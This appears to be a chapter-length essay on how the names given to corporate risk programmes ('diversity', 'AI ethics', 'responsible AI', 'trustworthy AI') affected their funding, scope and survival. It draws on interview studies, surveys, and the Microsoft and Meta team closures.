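In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration cut back civil rights enforcement, which weakened the legal argument. Personnel experts then began to defend job postings and performance evaluations as efficient ways to manage "human resources", much as an earlier generation had done. For programmes with a more obvious link to civil rights, consultants such as R. Roosevelt Thomas replaced the language of legal compliance with "diversity management". They argued that the future workforce would include more women and minorities, so a company that managed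 them badly would lose money.

Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, attribute the programmes' survival to the specialists whom companies had hired during the 1970s. These specialists had an interest in keeping the programmes going, and they worked out the new justification together through their professional networks. The history therefore does not show that the change of name caused the programmes to survive. Companies also still faced private lawsuits under the Civil Rights Act, which gave them a reason to keep the programmes under any name.

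The term "diversity" came to cover more differences than civil rights law did, which protected people on grounds such as race and sex. Edelman, Fuller and Mara-Drita (2001), in *Diversity Rhetoric and the Managerialization of Law*, analysed what management writers said about diversity. These writers added differences of thought, lifestyle, culture and even dress, so a company could improve its diversity by hiring people with different lifestyles. They also defended diversity by its benefits to business more than by the injustice of discrimination.

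Plitmann, in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* (2022), disputes how far managers were responsible for this. In *Bakke* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected racial quotas in university admissions. Justice Powell's leading opinion allowed universities to consider race only as one of many factors that make a student body diverse, not as a remedy for past injustice. A later ruling compared belonging to a racial minority with growing up in a particular region. The legal idea of diversity was therefore broad before most companies adopted it, and Plitmann argues that companies which applied it sincerely could not have achieved racial equality with it. If she is right, the managers' new word followed a change in the law at least as much as it weakened the connection to the law.

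The measures companies took under these names mattered more than the names to the people they were meant to help. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Plitmann reports that the odds that a manager was a Black woman fell by an average of 7% after companies introduced diversity training, and the odds that a manager was a Black man fell by 8% after they introduced diversity evaluations. Making a task force or an affirmative action manager responsible for diversity worked better. Mentoring also helped, although companies often set it up without diversity in mind.

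Legal wording may have contributed to the failures. About three-quarters of corporate diversity programmes cover the law in their training, and Dobbin and Kalev suspect that this leads employees to think their company is forcing the commitment on them. Plitmann reports this as one of several explanations. Another is that any training may be too short to change lifelong habits of mind. The two findings about legal language are compatible, because the threat of a lawsuit can persuade an executive to pay for a programme and still irritate the employees who have to attend it.

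Judging from this history, a broad, businesslike name may help an AI team survive a hostile government or a new chief executive, but the team's original purpose can get lost as it takes on other work. Suppose an "AI fairness" team becomes a "trusted AI" team and adds reliability, user satisfaction and brand reputation to its duties. It could meet all its targets for the year without testing any hiring model for discrimination. The team could guard against this by making a named person responsible for that test, in writing, before the name changes.

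The comparison works best for discrimination by AI, where the same civil rights law applies and victims can sue. It works less well for loss of control over AI, which has no identifiable plaintiffs and no comparable history of settlements. Personnel departments had also spent about twenty years building up their specialists before they needed the new vocabulary, while an AI risk team with five members and a two-year history has no such network of specialists to defend it.

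### Dropping "diversity, equity and inclusion"

The word "diversity" later became a liability in its turn. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no illegal programmes for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and large companies were by then already retreating from the phrase. The announcements of three of them show what they kept:

| Company (2025) | What it ended or cut back | What continued under another name |
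|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | Targets for the make-up of its leadership; a diversity pledge for suppliers | The diversity team, as the "Global Inclusion Team" |
| Target | Its three-year DEI goals; participation in outside diversity surveys | The supplier diversity team, as "Supplier Engagement" |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some training | The wider programme, as "diversity, opportunity and inclusion" |

McDonald's and Target dropped goals and outside commitments, which opponents could most easily attack in court or in the press, and kept teams under softer names. This suggests that the companies decided what to end based on legal and political risk, then chose names to suit what was left. Three announcements are too few to show how common this pattern was. They also do not establish whether the renamed teams kept their budgets, and a "Supplier Engagement" team may no longer look for minority-owned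 suppliers.

In the 1980s, Reagan's officials stopped pushing companies to run diversity programmes, whereas Trump's threatened companies for running them. AI risk teams could face either response. If a government merely loses interest in "AI safety", a company can continue the work under any name, and the team might survive by calling it "reliability". If a government objects to the work itself, such as adjusting a model to treat groups more equally, a new name offers little protection because officials can read the team's reports. Most AI testing is less open to legal challenge than DEI goals were, since a company rarely breaks the law by looking for faults in its own product.

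### Choosing whether to be a "nanotechnology" company

In the 2000s, executives had to decide whether to adopt the fashionable label "nanotechnology", which means engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. The word attracted government grants and investors, but also suspicions of hype and fears about toxic particles. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley (2013) used interviews with executives and archival documents to study how they responded. Some claimed the label, some distanced their firms from it, and others hedged by associating their firms with it only loosely, so that they could move closer or back away later.

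When executives decided whether to call their firm a nanotechnology company, they considered its technical abilities, but also how attractive the label was and whether it would make them look credible. An outsider who counted "nanotechnology companies" would therefore have missed some firms that did nanotechnology work and included others that did little of it.

Counts of "AI safety teams" or "responsible AI programmes" can mislead because the names organizations use may not match the work they do. A bank may have tested its credit models for decades under the name "model risk management", while a start-up may put "responsible AI" on its website before hiring anyone to do it. A head of AI risk could also hedge by calling her team "trust and safety" in a job advertisement, "AI assurance" in a sales document and "security" in a budget request.

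She would find this harder to keep up than the nanotechnology executives did, because their main audiences were outside the firm, while hers includes the finance director, who reads all three documents. Nanotechnology also has a physical scale, so a sceptical investor could at least ask how small the particles were. The finance director has no similar measurement for deciding whether a chatbot test belongs to ethics, safety or security, so there is more room to argue over its name and which department should pay for it.

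## "AI ethics" as the name

People in a meeting about "ethics" may each mean something different by the word. In Data & Society's *Too Big a Word* (2020), Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf describe four meanings it has in and around technology companies: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance.

People may call quite different questions about the same AI system ethical. Suppose a delivery company plans to let an AI system assign shifts to its couriers. An outside critic may ask whether the company should profit at all from couriers who get no sick pay. An executive may ask whether the system fits the company's published principles. A lawyer may ask whether it could lead to a discrimination suit, and a compliance officer may ask whether the engineers have done the required tests and paperwork.

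Philosophers, compliance officers and engineers often mean different things by "ethics". Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, contrast ethics as an open-ended philosophical inquiry with ethics as an organization's rules of professional conduct. A philosopher might go on asking whether software should set anyone's working hours, while a compliance officer needs an answer before the software launches. Engineers tend to look for something they can build or fix, such as a checklist or a program that tests for bias.

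These meanings can conflict. Moss and Metcalf point out that a data scientist could correct a biased algorithm by treating the disadvantaged group differently, but that treating racial groups differently might be illegal. An ethics team that answers to the lawyers might have to block a change that one devoted to justice would demand.

Critics outside the industry are the hardest to satisfy. "They want justice," danah boyd says in the essay, and she expects that compliance won't satisfy them. Moss and Metcalf think a company's own ethics staff is poorly equipped to deal with questions of justice. The name "AI ethics" can therefore raise hopes that the team has no power to meet.

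### Ethics owners

Metcalf and colleagues use the term *ethics owners* for employees responsible for coordinating ethics across a company. They interviewed 17 people, most of them in such roles, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. One interviewee had adapted the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for turning away problematic customers. She also spent a fair amount of her paid time criticizing her own industry.

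A broad moral word like "ethics" probably attracts people whom "security" would not. A sociologist who studies policing could see a place for herself on an AI ethics team even if she had no computer security skills. Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024), in *Management Structures and Functions*, found that some companies had hired philosophers with doctorates for their privacy and data ethics teams. One manager valued them because they asked what governments are for during a debate over whether to offer encrypted messages that the government could not read.

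The interviews don't establish that the name attracted these people, since a company that wants philosophers may choose the name to suit them. The word "ethics" also did not keep engineers away. Most of the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed had a strong background in computer science, a few had degrees in business or social science, and one came from the humanities.

The same breadth makes the work hard to assign. Ethics owners told Metcalf and colleagues that their job seemed close to the work of the legal, safety, content moderation, policy, research and product design departments, among others. Colleagues who "owned" security or legal matters had established practices and measures to follow, but ethics owners did not. In research that Hirsch and colleagues carried out between 2017 and 2019, most of the companies interviewed gave the work to a privacy manager. One such manager said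 her team had become "the de facto ethics team" because people kept bringing it questions that went beyond privacy.

The work is also hard to measure. Ohio State News' *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?* describes a manager who tried to turn human rights principles into questions that software developers could ask themselves, but gave up after 34 pages. At the meetings Metcalf and colleagues attended, ethics owners nearly always discussed how to include some measure of ethics in employees' annual reviews.

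A narrower name would solve only part of this problem. A team called "AI fairness" would know to test a hiring model for bias, but it would still have to decide how large a difference in the model's results for men and women was acceptable. In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that harms depend on the setting, so a solution for one product may not work for the next.

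Some of the people Hirsch and colleagues interviewed had recently put "ethics" into their own job titles. One privacy officer had described her company's global programme as "ethical data use" for about five years before renaming it. She explained that the programme already covered all the data the company handled, so the new name reflected existing work.

Another manager changed titles because her chief executive told her, "I want compliance out of your title." When she later moved from privacy officer to data ethics officer, she found that business units listened to her far more. She credited her new argument, which was about whether customers trusted the company, so the word "trust" may have helped her more than "ethics" did.

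### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

Ethics teams grew quickly in the years that followed, and researchers began to ask what they achieved. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Coworkers were usually friendly to them, but this seldom led to changes in products.

Launch dates were one obstacle. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior executives expected them to release products quickly. A former employee of a large technology company said the usual answer was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when it was too late to change much.

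Companies also judged staff by figures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics workers had no comparable figure. When one ethics worker offered engineers a toolkit for checking how a model performed for different groups, the engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and he often had no clear answer. An intern had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong.

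The same intern had three bosses in three months because of reorganizations. Few ethics workers could order anyone to do anything, so they relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganizations broke up.

These obstacles probably owe little to the word "ethics". A team called "AI security" that asked for two more weeks of testing would delay the launch just as much. Some interviewees worked on teams with names like "Trust and Safety" and had similar problems. Interviewees envied the formal checks that privacy and security teams had, but those fields are older, so their advantage may come from long practice and laws rather than from a better name.

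One interviewee, whom the researchers call Kate, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because she considered "ethics" "a loaded word". Instead, she told them she was there to help them make a better product, which in her experience everyone could support. Like the advocates who avoid the words "responsible AI", she changed her argument along with her vocabulary. She also found people generally happy to help, so we can't tell how much she gained by avoiding the word.

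*Minimum Viable Ethics* later reported on 26 interviews at eight companies, held between February and July 2023. The interviewees did similar work under the names "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "trust and safety". Trust and safety teams are common at social media companies, where they deal with harm that users cause or make worse, such as harassment. AI ethics teams work only on AI but address a wider range of concerns. The two kinds of team often had overlapping responsibilities, though the researchers describe their cultures and approaches as quite different.

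Part of that overlap arises because the researchers recruited trust and safety staff only if their jobs centred on AI ethics. They then analysed all the interviewees as one group. We therefore don't know whether teams called "trust and safety" got more cooperation or money than teams called "AI ethics", and the researchers suggest comparing the two fields in future work.

### The closure of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

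Microsoft had teams under two of these names at once. Its Office of Responsible AI wrote rules and principles, while its Ethics and Society team helped designers apply them to products. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven. Microsoft closed the team on 6 March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company, but kept the Office of Responsible AI.

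Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, suggested that Microsoft must have asked itself whether a company could focus too much on AI ethics. Platformer obtained a recording that points to a different reason. In it, John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team after the reorganization that the chief executive and chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

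The names may not explain why the "responsible AI" group survived and the "ethics" group did not, because the two groups did different jobs. The "ethics" group examined each product and suggested changes to it, which often delays a launch, while the "responsible AI" group set principles, which need not. Microsoft might have closed a "responsible product design" team for the same reason, and nothing in the reported remarks suggests that executives disliked the word "ethics".

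The team used business arguments as well as moral ones. In 2022 it examined Bing Image Creator, a tool that could imitate an artist's style if a user typed in the artist's name. In its memo, the team called one of OpenAI's terms of service "ethically suspect" and warned of bad publicity and damage to Microsoft's brand. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in test countries, while Microsoft says it modified the tool to address the team's concerns. If the employees are right, neither kind of argument persuaded Microsoft to adopt the proposals before the launch.

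The closure is also a poor measure of how much risk work Microsoft did. Most of the team's members moved to other jobs in the company during the reorganization, and Microsoft said that it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles over the previous six years. Uptake could have risen even as the team with "ethics" in its name disappeared, or the people who moved could have stopped doing ethics work. Headcounts by task from before and after the closure would show which happened, but Microsoft's statement included no figures.

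The episode does show that the name has a drawback for employers. A company that closes an ethics team can expect headlines about its ethics, which may make other companies reluctant to set one up.

### Counting words at OpenAI

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analyses what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. The main collection of 454 documents contains 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications. "Ethics" and related words such as "unethical" appeared in only 16 of the web articles (3.8%). They were more common in research, appearing in 31 of the 180 publications (17.2%) that the researchers checked to put the collection together.

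The researchers also counted how often groups of related words appeared in the web articles each year:

| Word group | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Responsible | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 28 |
| Ethics | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

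In 2024, OpenAI's website used "safe" and its variants almost 100 times as often as "ethics". The gap is too large to be an accident. The company preferred the language of safety in public, but the word counts are much weaker evidence about the work it did.

Some of the counted words have nothing to do with the subject. The article that used "ethics" most often announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word appeared only because he had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber. "Policy" peaked at 143 uses in 2017, when it was mostly a technical term for the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action. By 2023 it more often meant company rules and public policy. Some of the uses of "safety" in 2019 came from Safety Gym, a piece of OpenAI software.

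Counting mentions of "ethics" can also miss articles that discuss an ethical problem without using the word. OpenAI had labelled 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. An article about a model that gives women worse career advice would add nothing to the count if it used only the word "bias".

Length could also explain part of the difference between 17.2% and 3.8%, because a research paper is usually much longer than a web article and so has more chances to include any given word at least once. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that the audience explains the difference, because academics expect some mention of ethics. As evidence, they note that OpenAI worked with outside co-authors on two of the three publications that used the word most. The third was *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, whose title shows that people can also invite social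 scientists into the work under the name "safety".

Wilfley and colleagues argue that emphasizing safety favours technical staff over people with a wider range of values. This is plausible, especially since ethics and safety researchers mostly work in separate communities. But the study has no data on whom OpenAI hired or what it spent. A company that hired mainly technical staff for other reasons would also write mostly about safety, because those staff use that word.

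### Ethics washing

Wilfley and colleagues also conclude that their results show significant *ethics washing*. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means using talk of ethics to improve a company's reputation without changing what it does. Their counts don't fit this conclusion well, because a company that mentions ethics seven times in a year is hardly using the word to improve its reputation, though it could be using "safety" that way. To show washing under either word, researchers would have to compare what the company says with what it does, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to future research.

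Such a gap between words and actions is an example of *decoupling*. Ali and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the first, a company announces that it reviews every AI product for bias but doesn't do so. In the second, it carries out the reviews but launches the products unchanged. The second form is harder for outsiders to notice, and Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics especially prone to it because the results are hard to measure. *Minimum Viable Ethics* gives the example of a company whose ethics team got a fairness measure built into the system that engineers use to test product changes. An interviewee said that getting people to act on the results was a separate problem.

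Some insiders partly accept the charge of ethics washing. One engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Companies also copied one another's public gestures, such as statements of principles, partly because they rarely talked about the products they had decided not to launch. This secrecy also makes ethics washing easy to overestimate, since an ethics team's greatest success may be stopping a product that outsiders never hear about.

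Defenders of this work reply that a public commitment gives employees something to cite, even if the company made it for show. An engineer who objects to a military contract can point to a published principle and ask her managers to follow it, which is safer than telling them they are wrong. *Minimum Viable Ethics* draws on theories of organizational change in which employees can narrow the gap between a company's words and actions by presenting what they want as something the company has already promised. Moss and Metcalf add that the critics' larger goals probably require the dull internal procedures that the critics distrust.

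The interviews offer only modest support for this reply. Principles need people to apply them, and a former member of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team recalled colleagues who read the company's principles and said, "I don't know how this applies." Citing a principle also seems weaker than citing a law. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement among executives. Nobody in the study described a company principle as having that force.

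Ali and colleagues report that companies do not reliably carry out their ethics commitments, but that individual employees sometimes get changes made through persuasion and personal contacts. Companies that hire critics under the name "ethics" do not always want their criticism, and employees who press for changes can put their jobs at risk. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, a researcher on ethical AI at Google, lost her job there after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models.

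### Engagement, budget and scope

Engagement with ethics teams was mostly voluntary. *Minimum Viable Ethics* found that where neither law nor company policy required cooperation, the product teams that cooperated were often those whose members already cared about ethics or fairness. Some stopped when economic pressure grew. Many others may not have known that their company had an ethics team. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies about responsible AI or AI ethics teams, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six people from the researchers' own networks are far too few for an estimate, but ethics staff trying to influence every product should be better known than these replies suggest.

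A director at another company had heard of its fairness team but said, "I haven't had the need to consult the fairness team." Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

The best figures on budgets concern job titles. In a 2019 survey by Hirsch and colleagues, 17% of responding companies had a chief data ethics officer or someone similar, while almost 90% had a chief privacy officer. Companies that took ethics seriously were probably more likely to respond, so the true share with ethics officers may have been lower. Companies also had to obey privacy laws, which could explain the difference even if the name had no effect.

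Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers* reports that the role had not spread far beyond large technology vendors by 2025, although 79% of executives called AI ethics important to their approach. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said companies avoid the word "ethics" because it suggests a particular morality, which is awkward for a business that operates in many cultures. This is one analyst's impression, although it agrees with Kate's. Another explanation in the article is that smaller companies can't afford a separate ethics officer, so they add the work to somebody's existing job.

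Funding was also insecure. Several people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* lost their jobs shortly before or after the study, and one feared that such teams' work could be "wiped out overnight". One company laid off a senior AI ethics employee, and a volunteer continued some of the work. Some companies paid for whole teams where a law required something specific, such as model documentation or fairness in ad delivery, which suggests that legal duties helped secure funding more than any name did.

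The scope of the work was much narrower in practice than in principle. Ethics teams could usually get a product changed if they could point to a law, a benefit to product quality or a public crisis. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem posed no legal risk soon and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Another interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team turned to legal compliance, and felt that the work now served the company rather than those users. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content to encourage people to take part in civic life. The product team resisted because local content was too small a share of the platform's content to affect its main targets.

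## "Responsible AI" as the name

Companies usually call their written AI rules and regular reviews "responsible AI", and many use the term alongside "ethics". At Boston Consulting Group, a chief AI ethics officer and a Responsible AI Council jointly oversee the Responsible AI Policy, according to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. At IBM, an AI Ethics Board makes policy and an Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology manages the assessments. IBM renamed that office, originally the Chief Privacy Office, after its duties had grown to include AI and other new technologies.

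Nobody seems to have traced how the term spread. Large companies already had departments for corporate social responsibility, so a "responsible" programme probably sounded familiar to executives. Published documents may also have helped spread it. For example, Microsoft has published the form its teams use to assess the effects of an AI system, and anyone who copies the form is likely to copy the words "Responsible AI" too. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) modelled the research tool in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* on this form.

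Microsoft's form also suggests why the term suits paperwork. One of its fairness goals is that a system should work equally well for different groups of people. The team writes down whom the system could affect, which groups to consider first and how it might affect each of them. If the team decides the goal doesn't apply, it enters "N/A".

"Responsible" describes how people behaved, whereas "ethical" judges the result. A company can require responsible behaviour in a policy and check it in a review, and it can put the word in a job title. A completed form is some evidence that a team acted responsibly, but it can't prove that the product is ethical. A company also promises less by calling its AI "responsible" than by calling it "ethical", which probably appeals to lawyers.

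The term has no settled scope. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, defines responsible AI as the practices meant to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial and to keep them performing as intended. It lists 14 dimensions, including privacy, fairness, environmental sustainability, security and safety. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for fair machine learning, AI ethics and algorithmic bias. So one company's responsible AI team might test whether attackers can steal a model, while another's might check only whether the model treats women and men alike.

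The broader definition gives a team conflicting duties. Stanford HAI reports recent experiments in which training a model to improve on one dimension consistently made it worse on others, with gains in privacy, for example, reducing fairness. A team in charge of both has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and the word "responsible" doesn't help it choose.

### The European Union's "trustworthy AI"

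The European Union prefers *trustworthy AI*. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that call AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. The term covers nearly the same subjects as responsible AI. Stanford HAI cites the guidelines as a reference for 13 of its 14 dimensions, all except the factual accuracy of a system's output.

But "trustworthy" describes a system, while "responsible" describes the people who build and run it. Legislators have good reason to focus on the product when they set conditions it must meet before anyone can sell it. A company that calls its system "trustworthy" takes a risk, because a single bad failure could show that it isn't. If the company had called itself "responsible" instead, it could still say after the failure that it had acted responsibly.

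Organizations that call AI "trustworthy" are also asking the public to trust it. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) complained that AI companies had come to the summit to promote AI safety and trustworthy AI, and asked, "Why must we trust AI?" A company that says "responsible AI" avoids this question but invites people to ask who is responsible.

### Advocates who avoid the term

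The most direct evidence on how the name works inside companies comes from Duran and colleagues, who studied 22 advocates of responsible AI. Two of the three researchers, Passi and Vorvoreanu, work at Microsoft, and 16 of the advocates worked at the same company as they did. This probably made the advocates more candid, but one company's culture dominates the results, although the other six advocates gave very similar accounts. Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Another six did formal work on it as volunteers, such as training product teams, and the remaining eight raised it while doing other jobs.

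The researchers identified 14 strategies that advocates used to address five problems, which ranged from colleagues never having heard of responsible AI to teams not knowing how to fix a risk they had found. Most of the strategies don't depend on the name. Advocates spoke up in meetings, built networks of allies and wrote short documents that a sympathetic manager could pass on. One advocate showed executives a table of 50 rows, all red, to make clear how far behind the company was, then told them how many people it would take to catch up.

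One strategy with teams that saw responsible AI as an obstacle was to avoid the term. One advocate had heard somebody warn that "the RAI people will not be happy", which suggests that people had come to associate the name with colleagues they should hide things from. The user-experience researcher who talked about good design instead of "RAI" kept the same principles and thought the change of language helped. She also had the team document the system's possible harms together, so involving them may have contributed as much to her success as her choice of words.

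The advocate who dropped the usual terms when they annoyed people came closer to changing the name while keeping the content. The team did much the same exercise, imagining that three things had happened a year from now and discussing how to reduce the risk, but the advocate didn't call it an "RAI workshop" or "harms modelling". However, the advocate did this only with groups that already seemed hostile, and nobody ran the titled version with a similar group for comparison.

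Some advocates instead applied the name to work a team was already doing. One, who told a product team that keeping AI away from confidential emails counted as responsible AI, explained that many colleagues "think it's an addition". The relabelling made the work look less like a new burden. Several others compared responsible AI with privacy or security, which their companies took more seriously. Duran and colleagues call these comparisons "common and effective", but their evidence is the advocates' accounts of their own work, and the study leaves tests of effectiveness to future research.

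An executive took one advocate's presentation as a charge of racism, although the advocate had worked with managers beforehand to strengthen the business arguments. The advocate had grown up in East Africa and sometimes used personal experience to argue for fairness. Duran and colleagues treat the episode as an example of the risk that coworkers will use an advocate's identity against them. If that is right, the executive was reacting at least partly to the speaker, and a different name for the work might not have changed his mind.

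Dropping the name also has a drawback where a company has a formal policy. One advocate described a review committee that told product teams they had to meet a minimum standard "or you cannot ship". It would be hard to invoke that committee without mentioning responsible AI. Another advocate compared the policy to a hammer and recommended tapping the nail lightly at first. Advocates could therefore begin with good design and save the policy for teams that refuse to cooperate.

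Duran and colleagues point out that the interviews took place when American policy favoured responsible AI. Advocates may have more reason to avoid the term now, especially in companies that want to please a government hostile to it.

### Staff who think it doesn't apply to them

Most employees are not advocates, and some think that responsible AI has nothing to do with their work. Between April and November 2023, Nahar and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings, working sessions and conversations at one organization. Its governance team had written templates and training materials and was coaching staff to use them, but the data scientists mostly ignored them. One developer said she would use the templates only if the organization required them, and another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

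When Nahar and colleagues asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate responsible AI with gender and race. Someone whose project involved neither could then overlook a privacy breach or a safety problem. If so, employees took the name to cover less than it did in the organization's documents. Deadline pressure could also explain the answer, since saying there are no concerns is the quickest way to end the conversation.

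The researchers then tried to get people's attention without changing the name. They asked 29 practitioners, most of them not advocates, to look for harms their own AI systems might cause, using a tool based on Microsoft's form. The tool used a language model to write short stories about such harms. Some participants saw ordinary stories, and others saw "sticky stories", which were more surprising, severe and concrete. In one sticky story, a maintenance system learns that few people use a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repair, until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

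People who saw the sticky stories spent ten times more time looking for harms than those who saw the ordinary ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. Since both groups did the same responsible AI assessment, the name can't explain the difference. A relevant example seems able to overcome indifference to the term, at least for one session. The study doesn't show whether participants later changed their products, and a data scientist with a client waiting might be less willing to read stories than a study volunteer.

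### What persuaded companies to spend

Wang and colleagues wanted to know why companies put more resources into responsible AI. In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies who had influenced such decisions or seen how colleagues made them. The researchers grouped the reasons under six headings:

- publicity, public awareness and demand from customers
- laws and the prospect of new ones
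- the company's legal form, funding and financial health
- arguments that the work would help the company succeed
- company culture and determined individuals
- how easy the work was to do

Every interviewee mentioned the fear of bad press. One said the most effective argument was to point to other companies' failures. Another explained that even a weak lawsuit could frighten a company, because the other side might obtain embarrassing documents before trial. None of the six headings is about the name, although several interviewees changed their language to suit the listener.

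One of them, whose company the paper doesn't identify, said that "the concept and the term is popular" and that people wanted to be seen engaging with it. If the chief executive had written to staff about rigour and quality, this person would present responsible AI as a form of both. Someone at a large financial company got the most support by linking responsible AI to promises on environmental sustainability. An interviewee at a large entertainment company found that people who cared about AI safety could also come to care about fairness, but only "through a lens of AI safety". This suggests that a name can matter a great deal to one group and little to others, as the word "tax" did in the experiment on carbon charges.

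"Responsible AI" is an *umbrella term*, a broad name that groups with different aims can share. The concerns it covers didn't all receive the same support. An interviewee at a large manufacturer reported "lots of great traction" for privacy assessments and bias testing, but said things were "a little murkier" for accountability, transparency and effects on workers. The interviewee thought this was because people already knew about privacy and fairness.

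Suppose a manufacturer introduces an AI system that sets the pace of work on a production line. The company's responsible AI team would probably get approval easily to test whether the system gives women worse shifts than men. The team might find much less support for asking whether the pace is injuring everyone. Both questions fall under responsible AI in a broad sense, but the second could lead the company to slow down production. Cost may explain the difference in support just as well as awareness does.

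The term's vagueness also makes it easy for companies to claim. The interviewee at the entertainment company said that companies were competing to look responsible although "no one agrees on what's enough". By contrast, a social media company was doing the work but kept quiet about it because it feared that journalists would criticize the attempt.

Wang and colleagues set out to learn from past successes, so their interviews contain more about arguments that worked than about how often the same arguments failed. The researchers also have no budget figures showing how much money each argument brought in.

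### The break-up of Meta's Responsible AI team

In November 2023, the news site The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that makes generative AI products, and others went to work on the company's AI infrastructure. Meta said the members would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The team was formed in 2019 and had already shrunk in layoffs earlier in 2023. Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could put its ideas into practice.

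Meta's decision is evidence against "responsible AI" being the safer name, although Microsoft might seem to suggest that it is, having closed its Ethics and Society team eight months earlier while keeping its Office of Responsible AI. Both companies broke up their teams while hurrying to build generative AI products, and both moved many of the staff into other groups. One person interviewed by Wang and colleagues said that generative AI had made more colleagues see why responsible AI mattered, but had given more momentum to the business.

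There is a reasonable case for what Meta did. Separate teams often hear about a product too late to change it, as ethics workers at other companies have complained. Someone who sits with the developers can object earlier. But that person reports to a manager who wants to launch, and may soon be doing ordinary product work. As in Microsoft's case, the effect on uptake is unclear without figures for how much of the work continued.

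Closing a responsible AI team can also help this work at rival companies. Seven of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that publicity about companies mistreating or dropping their responsible AI teams gave other companies a reason to stand out. The interviews ended two months before the news about Meta, so the interviewees must have meant earlier cases.

### Which departments do the work and what they have to spend

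Surveys of staff and budgets usually ask about "AI governance", which includes most of what companies call responsible AI. In the survey for the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, very few organizations had a separate department for either. Most gave the main responsibility to a department that already existed:

| Department in charge | Share of organizations | Of these, share with an AI governance budget under $100,000 |
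|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 66% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 66% |
| IT | 17% | 65% |
| Data governance | 10% | 48% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 61% |
| Security | 5% | 71% |

Security departments were the most likely to have a very small budget, so classing AI work as security may not bring it more money. But the figure for security is based on at most about 30 people. Department names are also an imperfect guide to programme names, since a privacy department can run a programme called "responsible AI".

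Organizations that put ethics and compliance in charge look more committed in some respects. For example, 21% of them were recruiting AI governance professionals, compared with 8% of all organizations and 3% of those that put security in charge. But they were also much larger, averaging 43,460 employees against 24,565 for the whole sample. Large companies can afford both a separate ethics department and more recruits, so the word "ethics" may not have made any difference.

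A department sometimes gets AI risk work because it noticed the problem first. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department saw in 2018 that more advanced AI could create legal difficulties, and it brought in the IT department. The legal and data protection department still runs AI governance there.

Only 10 of 671 respondents said their organization would need no additional staff for AI governance in the following year. Most expected to need between one and ten more.

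A survey of business leaders outside China by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey found that the share of organizations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The number of AI governance jobs grew by 17% in 2025. Even so, 48% of organizations named budget constraints as an obstacle, and 59% named gaps in knowledge.

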